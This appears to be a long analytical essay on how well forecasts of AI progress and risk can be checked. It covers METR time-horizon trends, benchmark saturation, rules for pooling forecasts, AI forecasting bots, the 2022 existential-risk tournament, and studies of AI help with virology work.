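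Individual horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects old and new tasks equally would mostly cancel out of the growth rate, but errors might not cancel if the estimates are worse for new tasks than for old ones.

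### How far back should the trend go?

The period used to fit the trend matters as much as the shape of the curve. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, those rates give horizons of 7, 10 and 23 hours by November 2026. The highest is about three times the lowest, even though all three curves are exponential. Replacing the straight line with the seven-month doubling also makes a threefold difference.

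According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR had already noted the possibility of this faster rate in its original report, which said the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months. Caution was reasonable, since that estimate used just six data points. Sea ice forecasters face the same choice between a short fitting period, which adapts sooner, and a long one, which is less easily skewed.

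In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Both were responding to METR's revised tasks and to results for newer AI models.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year and gave a trend baseline alongside her forecast. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Her median was 24 hours because she thought growth might have sped up, and she put a 60% chance on a result between about 15 and 40 hours.

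In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she thought her January forecast was much too low. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. But few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median, and closer to that than to the trend. The year is not over and the tasks have changed, but her original forecast now looks better than she thought in March.

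### Forecasting from computing power or earlier AI models

Some forecasters predict what AI will be able to do from the computing power used to train it, rather than by extending a benchmark's own trend. Steinhardt partly did this in 2022. He listed possible sources of improvement on the MATH benchmark, such as larger AI models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each would add. The gains he found easy to imagine came to about 14 points, while the actual gain, by his count, was 18. He had identified most of the sources, but forgot that larger AI models would also train on more data.

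In 2025 similar reasoning pointed to faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August, because AI companies were greatly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from whether its attempts succeed. The companies did so, but there was no very large jump in ability. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* later cited computing power as a reason to expect growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. As of November 2026 time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived.

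The person who analyzed the survey for Epoch AI also made a forecast that was too high. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by December, but it was 40.7%. He had considered simulations based on the few available scores. He had also considered that about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so an AI model that could solve most of those might score close to 75%. He thinks he relied too much on o3's sudden jump and on difficulty levels that do not match how hard problems are for AI.

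These were real tests, because the forecasters gave their reasons before the results were known. But each is a single forecast, and there are too few to show whether the methods have skill.

Newer methods link several measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead fitted a relationship between the leading AI company's revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending both trends gives tenfold revenue growth a year. They expected growth to slow soon, and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They published this in August 2026, so it is too early to test it on later data.

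The amount of computing power used is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, but it could not rule one out. If researchers later learn the true figures and use them in a hindcast, they will have information that live forecasters lacked, as sea ice researchers do when they start from data that arrived too late for a live forecast.

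A good forecast of a benchmark can still be a poor guide to AI's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's trend may still hold for METR's own tasks, because real work is messier and success is harder to define. METR's latest tests also suggest a gap between benchmark performance and usefulness. When AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

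### When a benchmark runs out

AI models can improve so quickly that a benchmark stops being worth forecasting. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Over those 14 months, the best model's odds of solving a problem rose about 770-fold.

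Once the record is 97.6%, a forecast of "no change" can miss by at most 2.4 points, so forecasters have little room to beat it. Small differences between top scores may also come from faulty questions. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors.

A yearly forecast of Tier 4 scores would therefore have had only one or two useful outcomes. AI forecasters seldom have anything like the decades of September outcomes available for sea ice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge AI models for years now saturate within months.

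Testers can extend a series with harder tasks if they link the new tasks to the old ones by running the same AI models on both and measuring how much the scores change. METR's January revision changed the estimated horizons of existing AI models, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A forecaster who had predicted a horizon on the old tasks could have been wrong on the new ones even if AI models had improved as expected.

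## Does combining forecasts of AI progress make them more accurate?

Combining forecasts probably makes predictions of AI progress more accurate, but nobody appears to have tested this on AI questions alone. In the most relevant study, which covered several subjects, the median was much more accurate than a typical participant. But a median can't correct an error that most forecasters share, and most have expected too little progress on AI benchmarks. Combining helps least with long-range forecasts of dates, where groups with different views of how AI will develop disagree by decades. AI systems now make forecasts too, and a team of ten does about as well as ten professionals, though the questions were mostly not about AI.

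### How much better is the median?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If participants' scores followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Choosing between superforecasters and experts mattered much less, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But these results also cover questions on other topics, so the gain on the AI questions could have been larger or smaller.

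AI Digest's survey for 2025 was almost entirely about AI. Its organisers ranked 413 forecasters by accuracy but have not said where the combined forecast would have ranked. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st. All three did well on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the combined forecast was too low, and did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress. Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low on the same question. Anyone with all the individual forecasts could easily check how often that happened.

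General forecasting provides more evidence. On Metaculus, where most questions are not about AI, the combined forecast ranks among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period. A few people do better in any given period, but they are hard to identify beforehand.

### Four ways to combine probabilities

Suppose five people give probabilities of 60%, 65%, 70%, 90% and 99% that an AI model will pass some test this year. The median is 70% and the mean is about 77%. Another method is to average the log odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

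$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \text{combined probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-aL}}$$

With $a = 1$, this gives 85%. A larger $a$ pushes the answer further from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. With $a = 1.5$, the answer is 93%.

| Rule | Combined probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
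| Mean | 77% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Average log odds | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Average log odds, extremised | 93% | 0.005 | 0.87 |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat very confident forecasters. If the fifth forecaster had said 99.9% instead of 99%, the median would not have changed and the mean would have risen by 0.2 points, but the average log odds would have risen from 85% to 90%. Such a large increase is reasonable if the forecaster knows something the others don't, but it is a serious mistake if they are just careless with high probabilities.

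A combined forecast should sometimes be more extreme than most of the forecasts that went into it, because the forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each of them says 75%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds by 27 and say 96%, which is what the formula gives with $a = 3$. But if all three people had read the same paper, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 75% would be right. The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, and people who forecast AI share a lot of it.

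A Metaculus analysis from before 2025 compared the site's usual median forecast on resolved AI questions with one that gave more weight to people with good track records and extremised the result. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the more elaborate forecast did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207 for the median. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the median did better, scoring 0.096 against 0.103 on the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for every threshold the answer might fall below.

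One of the analysts explained that the median was already overconfident on the worst of the quantity questions, and that extremising made it more so. But the elaborate forecast used both weighting and extremising, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped on the yes-or-no questions. The sample was also small. In the analysts' simulations, even a perfectly calibrated median would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The plain median seems a sensible default for forecasting AI progress, and nobody has shown that another method is reliably better.

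### When everyone is too low

If every forecast is below the outcome, the median is below it too, and so is any other average. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to four AI achievements that later happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. The average Brier scores were 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Averaging the two groups' probabilities gives a score of 0.69, hardly better than the 0.70 expected from choosing a group at random. All these scores look worse than they should, because three of the four thresholds were the results that AI reached, but the comparison between them is fair. Extremising would have made the combined forecast worse by pushing probabilities that were already too low closer to zero.

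The average error is large here because the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. Adding more forecasters with the same outlook would not have reduced it, just as adding more climate models does not remove a bias they all share.

AI forecasters can make the same errors because many follow the same benchmarks and read the same few reports, and most learn about a new AI model only when its developer announces it. When OpenAI announced o3 partway through AI Digest's 2025 survey, 138 people had already answered, and another 275 answered afterwards. None of the 138 could have used o3's scores unless they had inside information, and surveying another thousand people before the announcement would not have added that information to the combined forecast.

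The wording of a question can also affect everyone who answers it. *A major flaw*, a critique on an effective altruism forum, objects that when LEAP, the monthly expert panel, asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress, it gave no option to reject all three scenarios. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to choose it anyway, and averaging hundreds of responses can't recover the answer they would have preferred.

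Some evidence supports giving more weight to forecasters who have been right before, but the weights should probably depend on the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Steinhardt's forecasting contests, machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate benchmark progress. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. Weighting people by their overall scores would have missed this difference.

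According to the review, nobody knows whether such weights work for questions decades away. The 2025 survey gives a reason to doubt that they do. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark forecasts therefore could not show which group was right about the longer term.

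### What a median can conceal

A median leaves out both the disagreement between LEAP's experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that the two were about equally large across all the questions. For example, the panel's median forecasts for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro were low. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd reports a score of 53% for the end of 2025. If that score covers the same problems, the optimistic quarter was much closer to the truth than the median.

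A median can also be an answer that nobody believes. Suppose that five people expect some milestone in 2028 and five expect it in 2060. The usual median is 2044, which none of them expects. Averaging their probabilities for each year is more informative. If everyone is fairly sure of their date, the combined forecast gives about a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030, and very little chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2055. This rarely matters for sea ice forecasts, because the contributors' answers usually cluster around one value, but predicted dates for advanced AI often don't cluster this way.

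### 2027 or 2050?

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to differ by more than 20 years. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

| Who | Milestone | When asked | Forecast |
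|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
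| LEAP superforecasters | As above | April–May 2026 | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 |

The difference between the milestones explains only part of the gap. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower milestone than replacing lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works mainly with information. But the AI Futures Project also gave roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and that is a higher standard of ability than LEAP's. LEAP also requires that the AI be on sale at a reasonable price and that most panellists agree it exists. These requirements could easily delay the date by a year or two, but they are very unlikely to delay it by twenty.

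The forecasts also have different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development substantially, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for that possibility. If someone gives a 50% chance of the milestone by 2028 without a slowdown, no chance with one, and a 30% chance of a slowdown, their overall probability is 35%. LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 narrows the gap between the forecasts, because LEAP's median would be even later without it.

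In the six months between the surveys, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts considerably. But its most optimistic author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already expected early dates. On 2 April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, when the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly, he gave a 50% chance that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029. The later timing of the November forecast explains perhaps a year or two of the gap for him, and more for his co-authors, who had expected the milestone later than he did.

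Most of the remaining gap seems to come from different expectations about the pace of progress, which also appear in short-term forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours requires about 2.4 doublings, or one about every 20 months if it happens in mid-2030. At METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 17 months. The typical expert therefore seems to have expected a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters gave 2028, much closer to the trend, but their median date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'. The two groups may therefore agree about what remains to be done after AI can complete long tasks.

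The AI Futures Project expected progress to accelerate as AI took over more AI research. Its biggest reason for changing its dates was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which the group converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But if AI's share is the same across METR's whole range for the total speed-up, the speed-up due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.5 times.

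The group supported its new dates with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks, because some use related data. One extends AI company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, another extends Anthropic's account of how much of its research AI has automated, and a third combines those employee reports with an index of AI abilities. If people inside AI companies overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of these dates will be too early.

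*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other forecasters who revised their dates after reading the METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also lists many sceptics. It is reasonable for many people to revise their forecasts after reading the same report, but their revisions do not each count as a separate piece of evidence.

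Averaging 2027 and 2050 would make little sense, because neither group has given a particular reason for the result, about 2039. Weighting every individual equally would have a different problem, because six authors would hardly affect the median of several hundred panellists. Giving each group half the weight avoids this, but someone must then justify counting six people as much as hundreds.

Averaging probabilities for a fixed date is more useful, provided that the groups answer the same question. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it never arrives this century. Their chance for 2028 must be lower, perhaps 3%. If the AI Futures Project's chance is 50%, the average is about 27%. This number is rough, but a planner can see from it that very powerful AI before 2028 is a serious possibility, which isn't clear from the date 2039.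 I would be wary of taking it further. The two groups disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, and we will learn more about that from time-horizon measurements over the next year or so than from any choice of pooling rule.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now contribute forecasts too. Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. The organisers choose the ten best bots using other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't decide which bots make the team. They then combine each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

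For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of 20 means, for example, that one team gave that outcome 61% and the other gave it 50%. The table shows the bot team's average scores from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
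|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have almost caught up in about a year. The latest gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance, and so is the improvement since spring. AI was only one of many subjects in the questions, which ranged from elections to car deliveries, so the results don't show how well bots forecast AI progress.

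The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, nine did, yet the professional and bot teams scored nearly the same. This suggests that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the bots had more mistakes to cancel out. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own in the spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, according to Metaculus.

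Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. When the summer contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

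### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Adding more bots eventually makes the combined forecast worse. In the summer of 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Many of the extra bots were less accurate, but similarity among the bots may also have lowered the score. In the spring, Metaculus ran about a third of the bots itself and gave them nearly identical instructions to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most political questions, but it could make dozens of bots underestimate progress on AI benchmarks at the same time.

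Some developers choose AI models whose forecasts differ from each other. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament, which came 11th, took the median of forecasts from several AI models, including Grok, which was chosen because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after reading each other's forecasts and revising their own. Groups of different models improved slightly, but groups of copies of one model did not.

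Bots can also share an error by starting from the same number. On ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a combined forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Averaging forecasts that stay close to the price mostly reproduces the price. A less accurate forecaster can still be useful if it draws on different information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

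### Tests that contain the answers

An AI model can seem to forecast well because its training data include the outcome. For example, a model trained on data up to mid-2025 can answer questions about a 2024 election from memory. Climate hindcasts have the same leakage problem, but it is harder to prevent in AI models because a single fact is hard to remove from a trained model. Search tools can also leak answers, since an article dated before the event may have been edited afterward.

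*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists further reasons to distrust tests on past questions, including search results with the wrong dates and confusion about when an AI model's training data end. In some comparisons, researchers also rescaled the AI system's forecasts to improve their calibration but didn't rescale the human forecasts.

ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted (*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, 2024). In July 2026 its organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024 and so answered different questions, which means the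 result depends on how well the organisers adjusted for difficulty. Metaculus's tournaments allow a more direct comparison because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. A similar tournament with only AI questions, and with every individual forecast published, would show how well bots predict AI progress and whether their errors differ enough from people's to make combining the forecasts worthwhile.

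## Can forecasts of AI risk be checked?

Researchers can check some forecasts of AI risk. For frequent harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, they can count cases, although the count depends on what people report. For dangerous abilities, they can test AI models. A forecast of a rare catastrophe may never get a usable score, so the best evidence comes from checking whether the steps that might lead to the catastrophe are happening. But forecasters disagree about how much those steps matter.

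Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. Twenty years without the disaster would favour the first forecaster by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. It would take about 250 such years to favour the first by 20 to 1, whereas a single disaster would favour the second by 5 to 1. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

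### How climate scientists check old projections

Climate projections are easier to check than forecasts of AI risk because they are for dates, such as 2017, that are certain to arrive. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures later observed. Fourteen came from 11 research papers and three from the IPCC's first three assessments. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed rate of warming, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

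A projection can miss even if its physics is right, because someone also has to assume how emissions will change. Emissions and other influences alter the Earth's energy balance, and climate scientists call this change "forcing". Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of how much warming each model produced for a given forcing:

$$\text{implied warming from doubled CO}_2 = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

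Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the human-caused change in forcing, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.8, but the world warmed by 0.6°C from a forcing of 1.2. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both pairs of numbers imply 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the error came only from the assumed emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

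The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they considered perhaps the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, partly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore roughly 21% too high (1.54/1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

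A forecast can also look accurate because its errors cancel. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill score of 0.91 for temperature, against a baseline of no warming, but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues explain that several models of that period ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which exaggerated the projected warming, and left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which reduced it. Checking only the temperatures would have made these models seem more reliable than they were.

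The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because three are scenarios from Hansen's one model. The correction also works badly when the assumed path differs greatly from the real one. "No warming" was a weak baseline by the 1990s but a reasonable one in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

### A two-part check for AI

AI forecasters could copy this method by recording a forecast of inputs, such as computing power and investment, separately from a rule for how much progress a given amount of input will produce. Later, someone can score the input forecast on its own, then apply the rule to the actual inputs and compare the result with the progress that occurred.

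Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to grow tenfold in two years, and expects time horizons to double three times for every tenfold increase. A horizon of 10 hours would then become 80. If computing power actually grows a hundredfold and the horizon still reaches 80 hours, the forecast will match the result even though both of its assumptions were wrong.

Greenblatt's argument for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 was right about the growth in computing power but wrong about its effect. Readers could tell which part had failed because he published his reasoning as well as the date.

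The check is harder for AI because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. Progress also depends on better algorithms, and researchers often estimate their contribution as whatever progress computing power doesn't explain. That estimate makes the rule fit any outcome, so the check couldn't show that the rule is wrong. Researchers would have to measure the contribution of algorithms independently, for example by comparing AI models trained with old and new methods on the same amount of computing power.

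Forecasts of risk need a third part, an estimate of how much harm follows from a given level of AI ability. Forecasters disagree most about this part.

### A tournament about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an attempt to settle such disagreements by argument. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Between June and October, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning.

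The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts and scored better the closer they came. The table gives the median estimates for AI from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

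| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war.

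Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that strong believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

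There are also more ordinary explanations. In comments on the announcement, several participants said that the work took too long, that feedback came slowly, and that written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

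A survey after the tournament partly separated disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about what it would do. It asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about what AGI would do, so evidence that AGI is coming sooner would not close it.

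The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, most of whom were used to probabilities or already had settled views. But even a far smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the groups.

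### Did near-term accuracy tell the groups apart?

The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared all the participants' accuracy with their views on the risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero for every risk. The experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate, but someone who correctly predicts that test scores will rise quickly can still be wrong that this is dangerous.

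Reciprocal scores favoured the less worried participants. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts, so the score may partly measure how well they know their colleagues.

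More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If AGI arrives early, both groups will have been seriously wrong, the superforecasters more so. The extinction forecasts will stay almost untestable, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour an estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

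### A test that AI passed early

Forecasts of biological risk are easier to check, because researchers can test several of the steps that would lead to an AI-assisted epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

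Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in their own specialities. The result was a surprise partly because the abilities of existing models had not been measured. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already did better than the median virologist.

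The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Policymakers may find these conditional forecasts more useful than a single number, but they are even harder to score, since at most one of those futures will happen.

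### A test score is not a harm

A high score on written questions shows what an AI model knows, but to cause harm, someone still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped novices do such work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, including o3, with safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

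Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. These rates, 5.2% and 6.6%, were not significantly different.

AI may still have helped. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also tested novices using AI models from mid-2025, and both AI and people's familiarity with it have changed since.

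But the result was much less dramatic than one might have expected from o3's test score. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of participants who would complete the core tasks, and the forecasts were too high.

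| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

In the 2025 study, people had expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did. Here they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. So forecasts of AI harm aren't necessarily too low just because forecasts of AI benchmarks have been.

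### Counting incidents

Frequent harms produce a new count every year, so forecasts of them can build up a track record. The difficulty is that a count depends on three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses of AI} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

Suppose a database records 100 incidents this year. Next year people use AI twice as much, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and a new law triples the share of harms that companies report. The database will show 300 incidents, although the number of harms has not changed. If forecasts of harm were scored against the database, a forecaster who wrongly expected harm to triple would score better than one who correctly expected no change.

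The number of tornadoes recorded in the United States rose for decades, largely because radar and more observers caught weak tornadoes that people would once have missed. Counts of strong tornadoes are less affected because strong tornadoes are hard to miss. Similarly, changes in reporting should affect a count of deaths or large financial losses caused by AI less than a count of everything labeled an AI incident, but someone must still decide whether AI was the cause.

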